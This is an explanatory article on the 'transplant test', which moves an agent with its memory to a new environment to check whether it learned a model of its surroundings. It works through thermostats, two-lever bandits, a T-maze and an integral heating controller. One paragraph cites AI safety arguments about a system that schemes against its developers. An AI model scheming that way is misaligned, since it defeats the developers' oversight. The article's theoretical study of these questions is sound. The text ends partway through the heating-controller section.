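# Moving an agent mid-task to test whether it has learned a model of its environment, and where the test fails

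## What does it mean for an agent to have built a model of its environment?

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and earns a score for the result. Some agents act only on what they sense at the moment. Others store information from which they could predict the results of their actions, and this information is called a model of the environment. Both kinds may do the same job well, so it can be hard to tell them apart by their behavior. A transplant test tries to distinguish them by moving an agent, with its memory intact, to another environment partway through a task and comparing its later score with that of an identical agent that worked in the second environment from the start.

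The meaning of a difference in score depends on what counts as a model, and researchers use the term in different ways. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that they apply "world model" to predictors of physical dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Some would even say that a rule for choosing actions implicitly contains a model.

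### A thermostat and a householder

In one house, a thermostat reads the air temperature and switches the heating on when it falls below 20 degrees. In another, a householder works the heating by hand and, over some weeks, learns how fast the rooms warm up and how fast they cool at night. Both are agents in the sense used here, which doesn't imply awareness or purpose.

The environment is everything outside the agent that turns its actions into new observations and scores, here the boiler, walls and weather. The environment state is the environment's condition at a given step. It includes the temperatures of the air and the walls, though neither agent can read the wall temperature. The agent's internal state is whatever it carries from one step to the next. For the householder this is memory; for a computer program it may be a file, or numerical weights that change during the task. A policy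 is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action.

Zhu formalizes the same idea. At step t, the agent has a history h_t of all its observations and actions so far, and the policy assigns each possible action a probability based on h_t and the task. The next environment state depends on the current state, the action and the environment e, but the agent is not told which e it is in. In an unknown environment, the history is therefore useful even to an agent that can observe the whole state, because past transitions help to identify how the environment works.

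Suppose, for illustration, that the house obeys a simple law. Each hour the indoor temperature T changes according to

next T = T − k(T − T_out) + h·a,

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, a is 1 if the heating is on and 0 if it is off, k is 0.1 and h is 3. The householder starts out ignorant of k and h, but two hours of observation are enough to find them. With 16 degrees indoors, 6 outdoors and the heating off, the temperature falls to 15, so the house loses a tenth of the difference each hour. From the same starting point with the heating on, it rises to 18, so the heating must supply 3 degrees to cover the loss of 1 and leave a gain of 2. The householder can now predict that the house will stand at 18 degrees after one hour of heating and at 19.8 after two, and that heating from five o'clock will make it comfortable by seven.

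The thermostat contains neither number. It is a reactive controller, an agent whose action depends only on its current observation, so it doesn't need to store anything between steps. Many real thermostats do store one bit. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to remember whether the heating is already running, because at 20 degrees its action depends on that. It has memory but no model, because the bit affects what happens next but holds no information about how warm the house would be in an hour.

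The householder's stored estimates of k and h do support that prediction. A householder who also predicts the results of starting at five and at six, and picks the better time, is a planner, an agent that chooses actions by using a model to compare their predicted results. Besides the model, a planner needs a way to produce candidate actions and a standard for ranking their outcomes.

### Having a model, learning it and planning with it

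An agent can plan without having learned how its environment works, and vice versa. A manufacturer could ship a heating controller with k = 0.1 and h = 3 already in its memory. In a house where those values are correct, the controller would plan well without having learned anything there. A householder could learn both values but never use them, turning the heating on at five each morning out of habit.

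An agent can also use a model to act without comparing options. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) gives the example of a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model and then calculate its steering from an explicit formula, without searching through possible courses. (Demski notes that real missiles may work differently.) Such a missile uses its model constantly but is not a planner in the sense defined above.

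Here, a learned model is one that the agent forms from observations made during the task. Machine-learning researchers use "learned" more broadly, for anything that training produces. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that sufficiently general agents must have learned a predictive model of their environment. The learning they describe may have finished before the agent starts the task. A neural network that trained on records from a million houses, and whose weights then stay fixed, starts with a built-in model of houses in general. It may still form a learned model of a particular house if it keeps readings from the task in memory and can draw predictions from them.

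Most learned models depend on built-in assumptions. The householder could find k and h from two observations only by assuming that heat loss is proportional to the difference in temperature. The *World model* entry in the wiki of Dovetail Research, a group that works on the theory of agents, describes a similar process as typical. An agent begins with a class of possible worlds and narrows it as observations arrive, by something like Bayesian updating, which shifts probability towards the worlds that best predicted the observations. What an agent has to learn also varies. Control engineers speak of state estimation when the laws are known and the agent has to infer a hidden condition, such as the temperature of the walls, and of system identification when it has to find the laws themselves, such as the value of k.

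Theorists in this field often leave aside where the model came from. Dovetail's researchers expect many of the results they want to hold whether an agent starts with a reasonable model or acquires one. But the model's origin is central to a transplant test. If the householder moves to a draughtier house, where k is 0.2, the five o'clock start that should have given 19.8 degrees at seven gives only 17.8. A controller built with k = 0.1 would make the same error in that house, but it would also have made it if it had been installed there from the start.

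### What an agent does and what is inside it

Behavioural evidence about an agent consists of its actions and their results, while structural evidence concerns its internal parts and how they fit together. If the heating in a house comes on earlier on colder mornings, that is behavioural evidence that somebody is predicting how the house's temperature will change. But somebody following a chart that lists a starting time for each outdoor temperature could turn the heating on at the same times. A notebook recording that the house loses a tenth of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature per hour would be structural evidence of prediction.

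Demski's essay is mainly about a similar distinction, between selection and control. A selection process can try any of a set of options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs a single choice at the end. An algorithm that tests many settings for a neural network and keeps the best is an example. A control process gets only one path through the world, so after it acts it cannot go back to see how another action would have turned out. Thermostats and missiles are controllers, and so is a chess program in a real game, although the program also runs a selection process internally when it searches through possible moves. Calling something a selection process describes a good deal of how it works inside, while calling it a controller describes only how effective it is from outside, which is also what a task score measures. Demski presents selection and control as two conceptual clusters,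 without a formal definition, and admits to some remaining confusion about the distinction.

When a controller contains a search, the search usually relies on a model to predict what each action will do, so the model limits how well the search can work. The agent's score depends on what its actions actually do. An agent with an outdated model may therefore choose the option it predicts is best and still do badly.

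Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, would like to infer a system's internal structure from its behaviour. Wentworth gives the standard statement of the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The goal is to show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very probably has an internal world model and a search process. By search, Wentworth means a component that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, and that interacts with the rest of the system only through the goal and the plan. He does not mean listing and checking every action. The householder's reasoning would qualify if it could take "20 degrees by seven" or "18 degrees by nine" and return a starting time for either. The world model should also be a separable component, one that takes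 in observations and answers queries from the search, though Wentworth leaves open what the queries look like.

He also rules out in advance any answer that proves only that a successful system behaves as if it had a model. His example is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby, an early result that people often cite as showing that every good controller must contain a model. As Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the proof shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the variables of the system it controls. It does not show that the regulator actually carries out that reconstruction internally.

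The motive comes largely from AI safety. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) observes that many arguments about dangerous AI systems start from a particular internal design, such as a system that schemes against its developers, and then estimate informally how likely training is to produce it. A theorem linking performance to structure could give these estimates a firmer basis. It would also offer a top-down way to study what a trained network contains, whereas interpretability researchers work up from the network's components.

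Altair outlines a rough way to determine how much agent structure a system must have if it performs well. The structure he has in mind has three parts: a world model that starts with no knowledge of the environment and is updated, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those outcomes. He proposes running each policy in a large class across a wide class of environments, discarding those that score below some threshold, and asking how much of this structure the remaining policies must have. Ideally, a formula would give the minimum amount of agent structure in a system based on its size, how long it ran and how well it did. In 2024 Altair did not consider this even a conjecture, because most of the quantities were still undefined.

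The environments have to vary enough to rule out agents that succeed without a model. In mazes without loops, for example, an agent can always reach the end without a map by following the left-hand wall. Even a varied class of environments doesn't rule out a lookup table that pairs every possible sequence of observations with an action. Its designer chose all the actions beforehand, and nothing in the table changes once it starts to run. An agent at the other end of the scale works out what situation it is in and acts accordingly.

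However, a lookup table needs a row for each sequence, and hourly readings of ten distinguishable temperatures produce 10^24 possible sequences in one day. Altair therefore caps the length of a policy's description, hoping that any policy short enough to fit will have some structure. Agents with limited memory face the same pressure. If most situations an agent meets resemble nothing on its list, it will do better by working out what the present situation is than by relying on stored responses. The discussion of the theorems returns to how far lookup tables limit behavioural tests in general.

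Success across many environments is not enough to show that an agent has a model. Dovetail's researchers give an intuitive argument that it is enough in the wiki entry *Agent*. They argue that a sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another, so an agent that succeeds in both must use its observations to determine which one it is in, and must therefore have some kind of model. But a thermostat can hold 20 degrees in both a draughty house and a snug one without determining which house it is in. It switches on and off in a different pattern in each because the houses produce different temperature readings. The argument is stronger when the right action now depends on something the agent cannot currently sense, such as how long the house will take to warm up.

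Even inspecting an agent's internals might not settle whether it has built a model of its environment. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes an agent that starts with a rough plan, draws a batch of candidate models, scores each by how well it fits the modelling objective, and adjusts the plan to suit each model in proportion to its score. It then repeats the process with a new batch. Flint argues that this agent should arrive at the same plan as one that first forms explicit beliefs, but a search of its memory would never find a current best model. In the essay *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint notes that an agent with a related design, which merges perception with planning, has to keep all its raw observations, search a much larger space and repeat many demanding calculations. Agents may therefore tend to develop a separate model because it is more efficient, although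 neither text proves this.

Wentworth requires a model to be a separable component, and it is doubtful at best that Flint's agent has one. The agent does have a model under the looser definition used here, provided it keeps its observations, because they are stored information it could use to predict the results of its actions. The looser definition suits a transplant test, which depends on the effects of stored information and cannot show how an agent organises it.

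### How accurate a model has to be

No agent has a perfect copy of its environment, so some mismatch has to be acceptable. Dovetail's researchers start from the strictest standard, an isomorphism, which pairs every state of the model with exactly one state of the world and preserves all the transitions between them. A homomorphism is looser because it lets many states of the world correspond to one state of the model, as long as the transitions still agree. The researchers judge that even a homomorphism is usually too much to ask.

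The householder's model shows why. Let f(s) be the air temperature when the house is in full condition s, and let g be the model's prediction. For a homomorphism, g(f(s), a) must equal the air temperature that the house reaches an hour after action a, for every s. Suppose two evenings both begin at 16 degrees, the first with the walls still warm from the afternoon and the second after a week's absence. With the heating on, the air might reach 18.2 degrees on the first and 17.5 on the second. The model predicts 18 for both, and no rule that uses only the starting air temperature could get both right.

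The usual fix is to add an error parameter ε and count the model as a model if its prediction stays within ε of the truth. On those two evenings, the householder's model passes with ε at 0.5 and fails with ε at 0.3, so the result depends heavily on the choice of ε. With a tolerance of 3 degrees, even the rule "the next hour will be like this one" would pass, although it ignores the heating. In the simple house above, the temperature an hour later is 18 with the heating on and 15 with it off, so any prediction that ignores the action must miss one of the two by at least 1.5 degrees. Only a tolerance below 1.5 guarantees that a passing model has captured some effect of the agent's actions.

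A single number may not be enough to rank models either. One model of the house might be accurate on still nights but ignore sunshine, while another handles sunny days but ignores wind, and neither is more accurate overall. For such cases, Dovetail's researchers suggest a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. Zhu says a model should capture the properties that matter for its intended use, so a weather model need not reproduce every detail of the air. The householder uses the model to decide when to turn on the heating, so an error of half a degree matters only if it leaves the house cold at seven.

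## How does the transplant test work?

Suppose the householder moves to the draughtier house and wakes to a cold bedroom for the first few mornings. The householder may still be relying on the old estimate of heat loss. The new house is also harder to heat, so even someone who knew it well might not keep it warm on the coldest nights. A transplant test separates these explanations by comparing the newcomer with an identical householder who has lived in the draughty house all along.

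### The procedure

The test requires two environments, A and B, and at least two identical copies of the agent, which run the same program and start with the same internal state. The experimenter chooses the total number of steps, N, and the number of steps before the move, k. (From here on, k counts steps and no longer stands for heat loss.) The test then goes as follows:

1. Run one copy in A for k steps. Call its internal state at that point m_A.
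2. Run another copy in B for k steps. This is the native agent, and its internal state at that point is m_B.
3. Move the first copy to B with its internal state intact. This is now the moved agent. Give each agent its own copy of B, and put both copies in the same environment state, s.
4. Run both agents for the remaining N − k steps, and add up what each one scores on those steps only.
5. Subtract the moved agent's score from the native agent's. The difference is the transplant gap.

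Let V(B, s, m) be the expected score over the remaining steps in B, for an agent that begins them with internal state m while the environment is in state s. Then

transplant gap = V(B, s, m_B) − V(B, s, m_A).

The two terms differ only in the agent's internal state. Both agents have taken the same number of steps, so any advantage the native agent has comes from where it took them.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a setting where these steps make sense, and textbooks on AI and reinforcement learning use nearly the same one. The environment and the agent each have a rule for updating their state, and the score depends on the environment's state, which the agent may not fully observe. Moving an agent from environment A to environment B replaces the environment's rule but keeps the agent's rule and memory.

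The experimenter has some freedom in choosing s. It could be the state the native agent has reached after k steps, in which case the moved agent's copy of B has to be in the same state. It could also be the state A was in at the moment of the move, if B can be in that state too. This is always possible in Altair's setting, because all the environments in a class share one set of possible states, which makes performance in them comparable.

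Altair's setting also keeps the agent outside the environment, so events in A or B can change the agent's memory only through its observations. In practice, the experimenter must decide where the agent ends before moving it. If the householder keeps the heating figures in a notebook on the kitchen table, the notebook could count as part of the house or as part of the householder's memory. The decision matters because a householder who leaves the notebook behind may bring few expectations from the first house that could turn out wrong in the second.

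V is an average, but the scores from a single pair of runs may differ by luck. Suppose one action in B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, and both agents take it ten times regardless of what happened before. The true gap is 0, but the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a difference of 2 from one pair is weak evidence of a real gap. Over 100 pairs, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.18. In a simulation, the experimenter can also use the same random numbers in both runs, so that two agents that act alike get exactly the same score. If chance affects what the agents store during the first k steps, the experimenter should repeat those steps as well and average over the results.

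### Why a reactive controller has no gap

A reactive controller carries nothing from one step to the next, but it may do some processing within a step. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* divides an agent's work into three functions. "Observe" turns the environment state into an observation, "orient" combines the observation with the internal state to produce a new internal state, and "decide" turns that new state into an action. If the output of "orient" doesn't depend on history, the internal state is just an interpretation of the latest observation, and the agent is a reactive controller. Each function may involve chance, but this doesn't affect the proof below.

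Let V_n(s, m) be the expected score over n remaining steps in B, so that V(B, s, m) is the case where n = N − k. For n of at least 1,

V_n(s, m) = expected score on the next step + expected value of V_{n−1}(s′, m′),

where s′ and m′ are the environment state and internal state that follow. The claim is that for a reactive controller, V_n doesn't depend on m.

With no steps left, the remaining score is 0 whatever m is, so the claim holds for n = 0. Now suppose it holds for n − 1 steps, and consider two copies of a reactive controller with n steps to go, both in environment state s but with different histories. They receive each possible observation with the same probability. Since they use only the observation, they also choose each action with the same probability. B's rules then give both copies the same expected score on this step and the same distribution of next states. By assumption,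 the expected score over the last n − 1 steps from each of those states is also the same. The claim therefore holds for n steps, and by induction for any number of steps, so V(B, s, m_B) = V(B, s, m_A) and the gap is 0.

An agent with a non-zero gap is therefore not a reactive controller. Its time in A gave it a different internal state than time in B would have, and that difference affected its score. The proof requires the same s in both terms, because a reactive controller may well score differently from different starting points.

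The proof doesn't establish that the stored history amounts to a model. The thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 stores one bit and has no model, but it can still show a gap. Suppose house B is at 20 degrees, with 6 degrees outdoors, and follows the simple law given earlier for the first house. The native thermostat's bit is "on" because it was last heating house B, while the moved thermostat's bit is "off" because it was last letting house A cool. An hour later, house B is at 21.6 degrees with the native thermostat and 18.6 with the moved one. If the only remaining step scores 1 for a temperature of at least 19 and 0 otherwise, the gap is 1. If the two bits were swapped, the gap would be −1.

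A gap therefore cannot show that an agent's memory could support predictions, let alone that the agent compares predicted outcomes before it acts.

The result is also much weaker than the one Altair hopes for, which is a minimum amount of agent structure calculated from performance. It rules out only one simple design, but it doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture about how agents are built.

### The two levers

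A small example shows what the test adds to an ordinary record of scores. An agent has 20 steps, and on each step it pulls one of two levers. In environment A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The agent sees the reward from each pull, but nothing else distinguishes the two environments. The move comes after step 10, so the gap depends on steps 11 to 20. Pulling a lever doesn't change the reward it will give later, so B has only one environment state and s matches automatically.

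The first agent always pulls left. In A it earns 10 points in its first ten steps. In B it earns nothing on steps 11 to 20, whether it has just arrived from A or has been in B from the start. Its gap is 0 − 0 = 0, as the proof requires, because it stores nothing and acts the same way after any history.

The second agent, the committing agent, pulls the left lever on its first step. If that earns a point, it pulls left on every later step; otherwise it pulls right on every later step. If it starts in B, it earns nothing on step 1, switches to the right lever, and earns a point on every step after that, including all ten from 11 to 20. If it starts in A, its first pull earns a point, so it commits to the left lever. After the move it keeps pulling left and earns nothing, so its gap is 10 − 0 = 10.

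Both agents earn 10 points before the move and 0 after it, but only the committing agent learned something in A that failed in B. Since both scores drop by 10, the difference shows up only when each agent is compared with a native agent. The agent that always pulls left does badly in B because its fixed rule doesn't suit B, and more time there wouldn't help. The committing agent would have done perfectly well on the same ten steps if it had started in B.

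After the first step, the committing agent could store only one word, "left" or "right". A more elaborate agent might store a table of each lever's payoff and consult it before every pull. If the two agents always chose the same levers, they would have the same scores and gap, even though only one records the payoffs.

### Missing and misleading knowledge

A moved agent can fall behind a native one for two reasons. It may lack information that the native agent has gathered, or it may hold information from A that leads it to act wrongly in B. To distinguish between these reasons, the experimenter adds a fresh agent, an identical copy that enters B at the moment of the move with its initial internal state, m_0. The fresh agent knows nothing about A or B beyond what its designer built in.

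In the two-lever example, a fresh committing agent enters B at step 11. It pulls left and earns nothing, then pulls right and earns 9 points over the remaining nine steps. The gap splits around this score:

V(B, s, m_B) − V(B, s, m_A) = [V(B, s, m_B) − V(B, s, m_0)] + [V(B, s, m_0) − V(B, s, m_A)]

10 − 0 = (10 − 9) + (9 − 0) = 1 + 9.

The 1 is the loss from missing knowledge, because the fresh agent has to use one pull to discover that left earns nothing. The 9 is the loss from misleading knowledge, because an agent with no experience would have earned 9 points where the moved agent earned none.

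An agent that is willing to change its mind loses much less. Consider an agent that starts with the left lever, stays with a lever as long as it pays, and switches whenever a pull pays nothing. When it moves from A to B, it wastes one pull on the left lever, switches to the right and earns 9, the same as a fresh copy of itself. Its gap is 1, all of it due to missing knowledge. The scores on steps 11 to 20 are:

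| Agent | Native | Fresh | Moved | Gap | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commits after its first pull | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Switches whenever a pull pays nothing | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The native agent is a better standard for the test than a fresh agent, though comparing with a fresh agent also helps to interpret the result. The moved switching agent and a fresh agent both score 9, so comparing only those two would have missed the switching agent's memory. It would also have been less fair, because a moved agent has already worked for ten steps, while a fresh one is just starting.

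The size of the gap depends heavily on the timing of the move. With N steps in all and a move after step k, where k is at least 1, the committing agent's native copy earns N − k on the remaining steps, its fresh copy earns N − k − 1 and its moved copy earns 0. The gap is therefore N − k, of which 1 is missing knowledge and the rest is misleading. A move after step 1 of 20 gives a gap of 19, while a move after step 19 gives a gap of 1, with no misleading part at all. Yet the committing agent learns everything it will ever learn on its first pull. Its gap shrinks with a later move only because there is less time left in which to do badly, so a large gap isn't evidence that an agent has learned a great deal. (If k is 0, the moved agent hasn't yet been anywhere, and the gap is 0 for every agent.)

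The direction of the move matters too. If the committing agent starts in B and moves to A after step 10, it arrives committed to the right-hand lever and earns nothing, while a native of A earns 10. The gap is 10 again, but a fresh agent also earns 10, because its first pull happens to be correct. The whole gap is therefore due to misleading knowledge rather than missing knowledge. The split between the two depends on the agent's built-in starting guess as well as on what it learned.

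The second part of the split can also be negative, if what the agent learned in A is useful in B. Suppose the householder moves to a draughtier house with an identical boiler. The old estimate of heat loss is now wrong, but the old estimate of how much the boiler heats the house is still right. Under the simple law given earlier, a householder who already knows the boiler's output can work out the new heat loss from one hour of observation, while a fresh householder needs two. If the moved householder notices the error and recalculates promptly, they may do better than a fresh one, though still worse than a native.

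Even the whole gap can be negative. Suppose that in a third environment, C, the left lever gives 1 point on one pull in ten, at random, and the right lever never gives any. In nine runs out of ten, a native committing agent gets nothing from its first pull of the left lever, gives up on it, and scores nothing from then on. In the tenth, it stays with the left lever and can expect 1 point over the last ten steps, so its average is 0.1. A copy that moves from A to C after step 10 has already committed to the left lever and can expect 1 point. The gap is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The native agent does worse because it usually abandons the better lever after one unlucky pull. The gap still shows that stored history affects the score, since the proof shows that a reactive controller's gap must be zero.

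Agents that count their steps complicate the split. On entering step 11, the native and moved agents have both counted ten steps, while the fresh agent's count is 0. A fresh agent that expects 20 more steps may use several pulls on exploration that won't improve its score in the ten it actually has. This lowers V(B, s, m_0), so more of the gap looks like missing knowledge and less looks like misleading knowledge. The total gap doesn't change, because the fresh agent's score cancels out of the sum.

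### Related ideas

The transplant test doesn't appear to have a standard source, but it resembles other attempts to detect knowledge from the outside. The essay *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* begins with the similar problem of how to test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a closed physical system. The essay is part of a sequence that considers four accounts of such accumulation. Three look for a correspondence between the region and the world outside it, like that between a map and a territory. The fourth holds that knowledge accumulates when actions become more sensitive to the environment. The sequence presents significant counterexamples to all four.

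The fourth account is the closest to a transplant test, because an agent that uses stored information to suit its actions to B should do worse if that information came from A. One of the sequence's puzzle cases is a video camera that has travelled through space recording everything since the universe began. Its recordings would differ after a period in A and a period in B, but if it never acts on them, its gap would be 0. The transplant test detects stored information only if the agent uses it and using it changes the score.

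Another related test comes from an attempt to define optimization. It measures what happens when the connection between a thermostat and its room is broken, rather than moving an agent between environments with different rules. The room can be hot, warm or cold, and the thermostat can be set to high, low or off. On each step, "high" warms the room by one level unless it's already hot, "off" cools it by one level unless it's already cold, and "low" leaves it unchanged. At the same time, the thermostat's next setting depends on the room's current temperature. It is "off" for a hot room, "low" for a warm one and "high" for a cold one.

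If the thermostat's setting suits the room, there are three equally likely situations: the room is cold and the setting is high, the room is warm and the setting is low, or the room is hot and the thermostat is off. One step later, the room is warm in all three and only the setting varies, so the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1.6 bits. If the temperature and setting are instead drawn independently, with all nine combinations equally likely, the entropy one step later is 2.7 bits. The match between thermostat and room therefore lowers the entropy by 1.1 bits.

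A smarter thermostat accounts for the change it is about to cause. If the room is hot but the heating is already off, or cold but the heating is already on high, it moves to "low" because the room will be warm by the next step. From the same three starting situations, it always ends up with a warm room and a low setting, so the entropy is zero. When the connection is broken, the entropy is 2.2 bits, so the match reduces the entropy by 2.2 bits, about twice as much as before.

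When the setting is drawn independently of the room, a room may get a setting that suited a different one, which is similar to moving an agent with its internal state intact. But the measure captures how widely the outcomes spread, while a transplant gap is a difference in score. A thermostat that reliably drove every room to freezing would leave little uncertainty about the temperature but do badly at keeping people warm.

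The simpler thermostat also shows why the boundary between agent and environment matters. It picks its next setting from the current temperature alone, but breaking the connection still makes a difference of 1.1 bits because the setting already in effect affects the room during the step. If that setting counts as part of the environment state, a transplant test would match it in both copies of B, and the thermostat would be a reactive controller with no gap. If it counts as part of the thermostat's internal state, it moves with the thermostat, and a gap can appear.

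The result also depends on the starting distribution. Suppose all nine combinations are equally likely at first, and the system runs for one step before the comparison begins. For the simpler thermostat, breaking the connection at that point leaves the entropy one step later unchanged at 2.7 bits. For the smarter one, which takes its own setting into account, breaking the connection raises the entropy from 1.0 to 2.1 bits.

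## When does an agent without a model fail the test?

A reactive controller is certain to have no transplant gap only if both copies of B are in the same environment state when scoring starts. Otherwise, even a thermostat can look as though it learned something in A. Other agents may show a gap because they keep notes in the environment, or because they carry a setting that no longer suits their current environment.

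### A head start for the native agent

Suppose a thermostat with no memory turns the heating on whenever the air is below 20 degrees. It is 6 degrees outdoors, and house B follows the simple law given earlier. After the native thermostat has run for ten hours, its house never falls below 18.6 degrees. The moved thermostat goes into a second, previously unheated copy of B, where the air is 10 degrees. Over the next four hours the temperature there climbs to 12.6, 14.9, 17.0 and 18.9 degrees.

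If each hour that ends at 18 degrees or more earns a point, the native thermostat earns 10 points over the next ten hours and the moved one earns 7. Neither has any memory. The native thermostat scores higher only because it has already warmed the house, which takes time.

One more run exposes the error. Call the warm state s and the cold state s′, and try the moved thermostat in the warm house as well:

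V(B, s, m_B) − V(B, s′, m_A) = [V(B, s, m_B) − V(B, s, m_A)] + [V(B, s, m_A) − V(B, s′, m_A)]

10 − 7 = (10 − 10) + (10 − 7) = 0 + 3.

Only the first bracket is a transplant gap. The second is how much an agent gains from the house being warm when the agent did nothing to warm it.

Matching the thermometer readings is not enough, because the walls may still differ in temperature, as they did on the two evenings described earlier. If the houses are real, the experimenter may have to leave both houses empty until the walls have cooled too.

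In a simulation, an analyst can copy the whole state. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator suited to this, built at DeepMind to study trained agents from the outside. It records the state of the world and the agent's memory as separate variables at every step, and it fixes all the random numbers in advance. The analyst can therefore rewind a run, change one variable and continue from there with everything else the same.

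### Memory kept outside the agent

An agent with no internal memory can still behave as if it remembered. Déletang and colleagues showed this with a T-shaped maze in which a wide corridor leads to a left and a right exit. A tile at the start indicates which side the reward is on, with grass for left and sand for right. The agent sees only one tile in each direction, so it loses sight of the cue long before it has to turn.

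The researchers trained two agents on this task. One had a layer of LSTM cells, a standard kind of neural-network memory, and the other had no memory layer. Both nearly always found the reward, so their scores did not distinguish them. The researchers suspected that an agent might walk to the wall on the reward's side as soon as it saw the cue and then follow that wall to the end. To check, they let each agent take three steps and then pushed it to the opposite wall. The table gives each agent's estimated probability of reaching the correct exit, based on 1,000 runs with the push and 1,000 without.

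| Agent | Cue | Not pushed | Pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Grass | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| With memory | Sand | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Without memory | Grass | 0.990 | 0.107 |
| Without memory | Sand | 0.977 | 0.004 |

The agent with memory crossed back and collected the reward. The agent without memory usually followed whichever wall it was now next to, because its position had been its only record of the cue and the push changed that position.

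A transplant would have a similar effect. Suppose the experimenter moves each agent from maze A, which has the grass tile, to maze B, which has the sand tile, when it is halfway down the corridor. A native of B is already at the right-hand wall by then. If the experimenter puts the moved agent there too, the one without memory should go right, like the native, and have no gap. The one with memory should cross to the left, because it still remembers grass, and miss the reward. But if the moved agent stays at the left-hand wall, both agents will probably miss the reward, and the one without memory will seem to have learned something about A.

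The pushed runs with the grass cue come close to the matched version of this test. The agent with memory went left in 99.6% of them, while the agent without memory went right in about 89%. A reactive controller should have gone right nearly every time, as an unpushed agent at the same spot did. The difference may be because the push didn't leave it on quite the same tile.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of memory mathematically in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. If Alice folds the corner of a page whenever she stops reading, she can infer from a folded corner that she has seen that page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without losing any information about what the agent will observe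 next. An agent that can see the artifact therefore has less to remember.

To measure how much less, they compare an environment that contains artifacts with a copy of it. The copy has the same observations, actions and rewards, but enough added randomness that no observation guarantees anything about the past. An agent externalizes memory if no agent of the same design and equal or smaller capacity can perform as well in the copy as it does in the original.

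In the experiments, agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with 30 runs for each setting. The simplest agents estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels they could see. When the shortest path was drawn on the floor, agents with 16 weights per action earned more reward than agents with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, agents with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal. Even with only a random path or a few geometric landmarks, agents with 256 weights outperformed agents with 400 weights and an empty floor.

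Calling a ready-made path the agent's memory is a stretch, because the path would guide a newcomer just as well. In a more relevant experiment, each agent left a trail that gradually faded. Agents with 256 weights that could see their own trail did at least as well as larger agents that left none, but for agents with 400 weights the evidence fell short of the usual 5% significance level. The agents received no reward for leaving or reading a trail. Martin and colleagues compare their result with slime mould, whose trails some researchers regard as a form of external memory.

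When an agent like this moves to B, it keeps its weights but loses the trail it left in A, which served as its notes. The native agent still has its own trail, so the moved agent may do worse even if nothing it learned in A is false in B. Two controls can check for this. The experimenter can keep the agent in A and hide its trail. If its score falls there too, it relied partly on the trail. The experimenter can also give the moved agent a copy of the native agent's surroundings, including the trail. If the gap then disappears, the missing trail caused it. Any gap that remains must come from what the agent carries inside it.

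### Internal states that no longer fit

A misleading gap can remain even when the surroundings match. The gap in the earlier example of the thermostat with one stored bit did not depend on any difference between the two houses. It could have appeared between two runs in the same house that were at different points in their heating cycles.

The experimenter can therefore try a sham move, taking the agent from one copy of A to another that has had different weather or luck, and matching the environment states as usual. Both copies have the same rules, so a gap after a sham move cannot come from a rule of A that is false in the new place. The size of this gap shows how much of the gap after a real move might come from the disruption alone.

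A heating controller that adjusts itself to the room is a harder case. Let x be the number of degrees above the target temperature, u the heat supplied at each step and d the heat that the room loses. The controller also stores a number, I. At each step,

x next = x + u − d

u = −0.5x + I

I next = I − 0.1x.

The term −0.5x responds to the current error. The variable I changes a little whenever the room is too warm or too cold, so it accumulates past errors. Control engineers call this integral action. The controller comes to rest only when x is 0 and u equals d, so in a room where d is 5, I settles at 5.

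If we now move the controller, with x at 0, to a room where d is 2, it supplies 5 units of heat where 2 would do, so the room ends the first step 3 degrees too warm. On the second step, I is still 5 because the last error the controller measured was 0, so u is −1.5 + 5 = 3.5 and the room rises to 4.5 degrees above target. On the third, I has fallen to 4.7 and the room reaches 4.95 degrees above target. It then cools to within a degree of the target by the tenth step. The native controller, with I = 2, keeps x at 0 throughout.

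If the score loses a point for each degree of error at the end of a step, the moved controller loses 30.9 points in ten steps and the native loses none. The same calculation for other rooms, with every controller starting at x = 0 and a fresh one at I = 0, gives these losses:

| Heat loss in the new room | Native | Fresh | Moved from a room with d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 51.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 41.2 | 10.3 |
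| 2 | 0 | 20.6 | 30.9 |

The first row is a sham move, and the controller passes it. Its gap then grows in proportion to the difference in heat loss between the rooms. Its experience in A helps it do much better than a fresh controller in the room where d is 4, but leaves it worse off than a fresh controller in the room where d is 2. An outdated estimate of heat loss would produce this pattern, but a disturbance caused by the move itself wouldn't.

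### Is the heating controller a false alarm?

There is a good case that the controller does have a model. Once it has settled in room A, I equals that room's heat loss, and anyone who knew the law of the room could predict the next temperature as x + u − I. After the move, that prediction is wrong by exactly the difference in heat loss between the two rooms, because the controller learned I during the task and only in room A.

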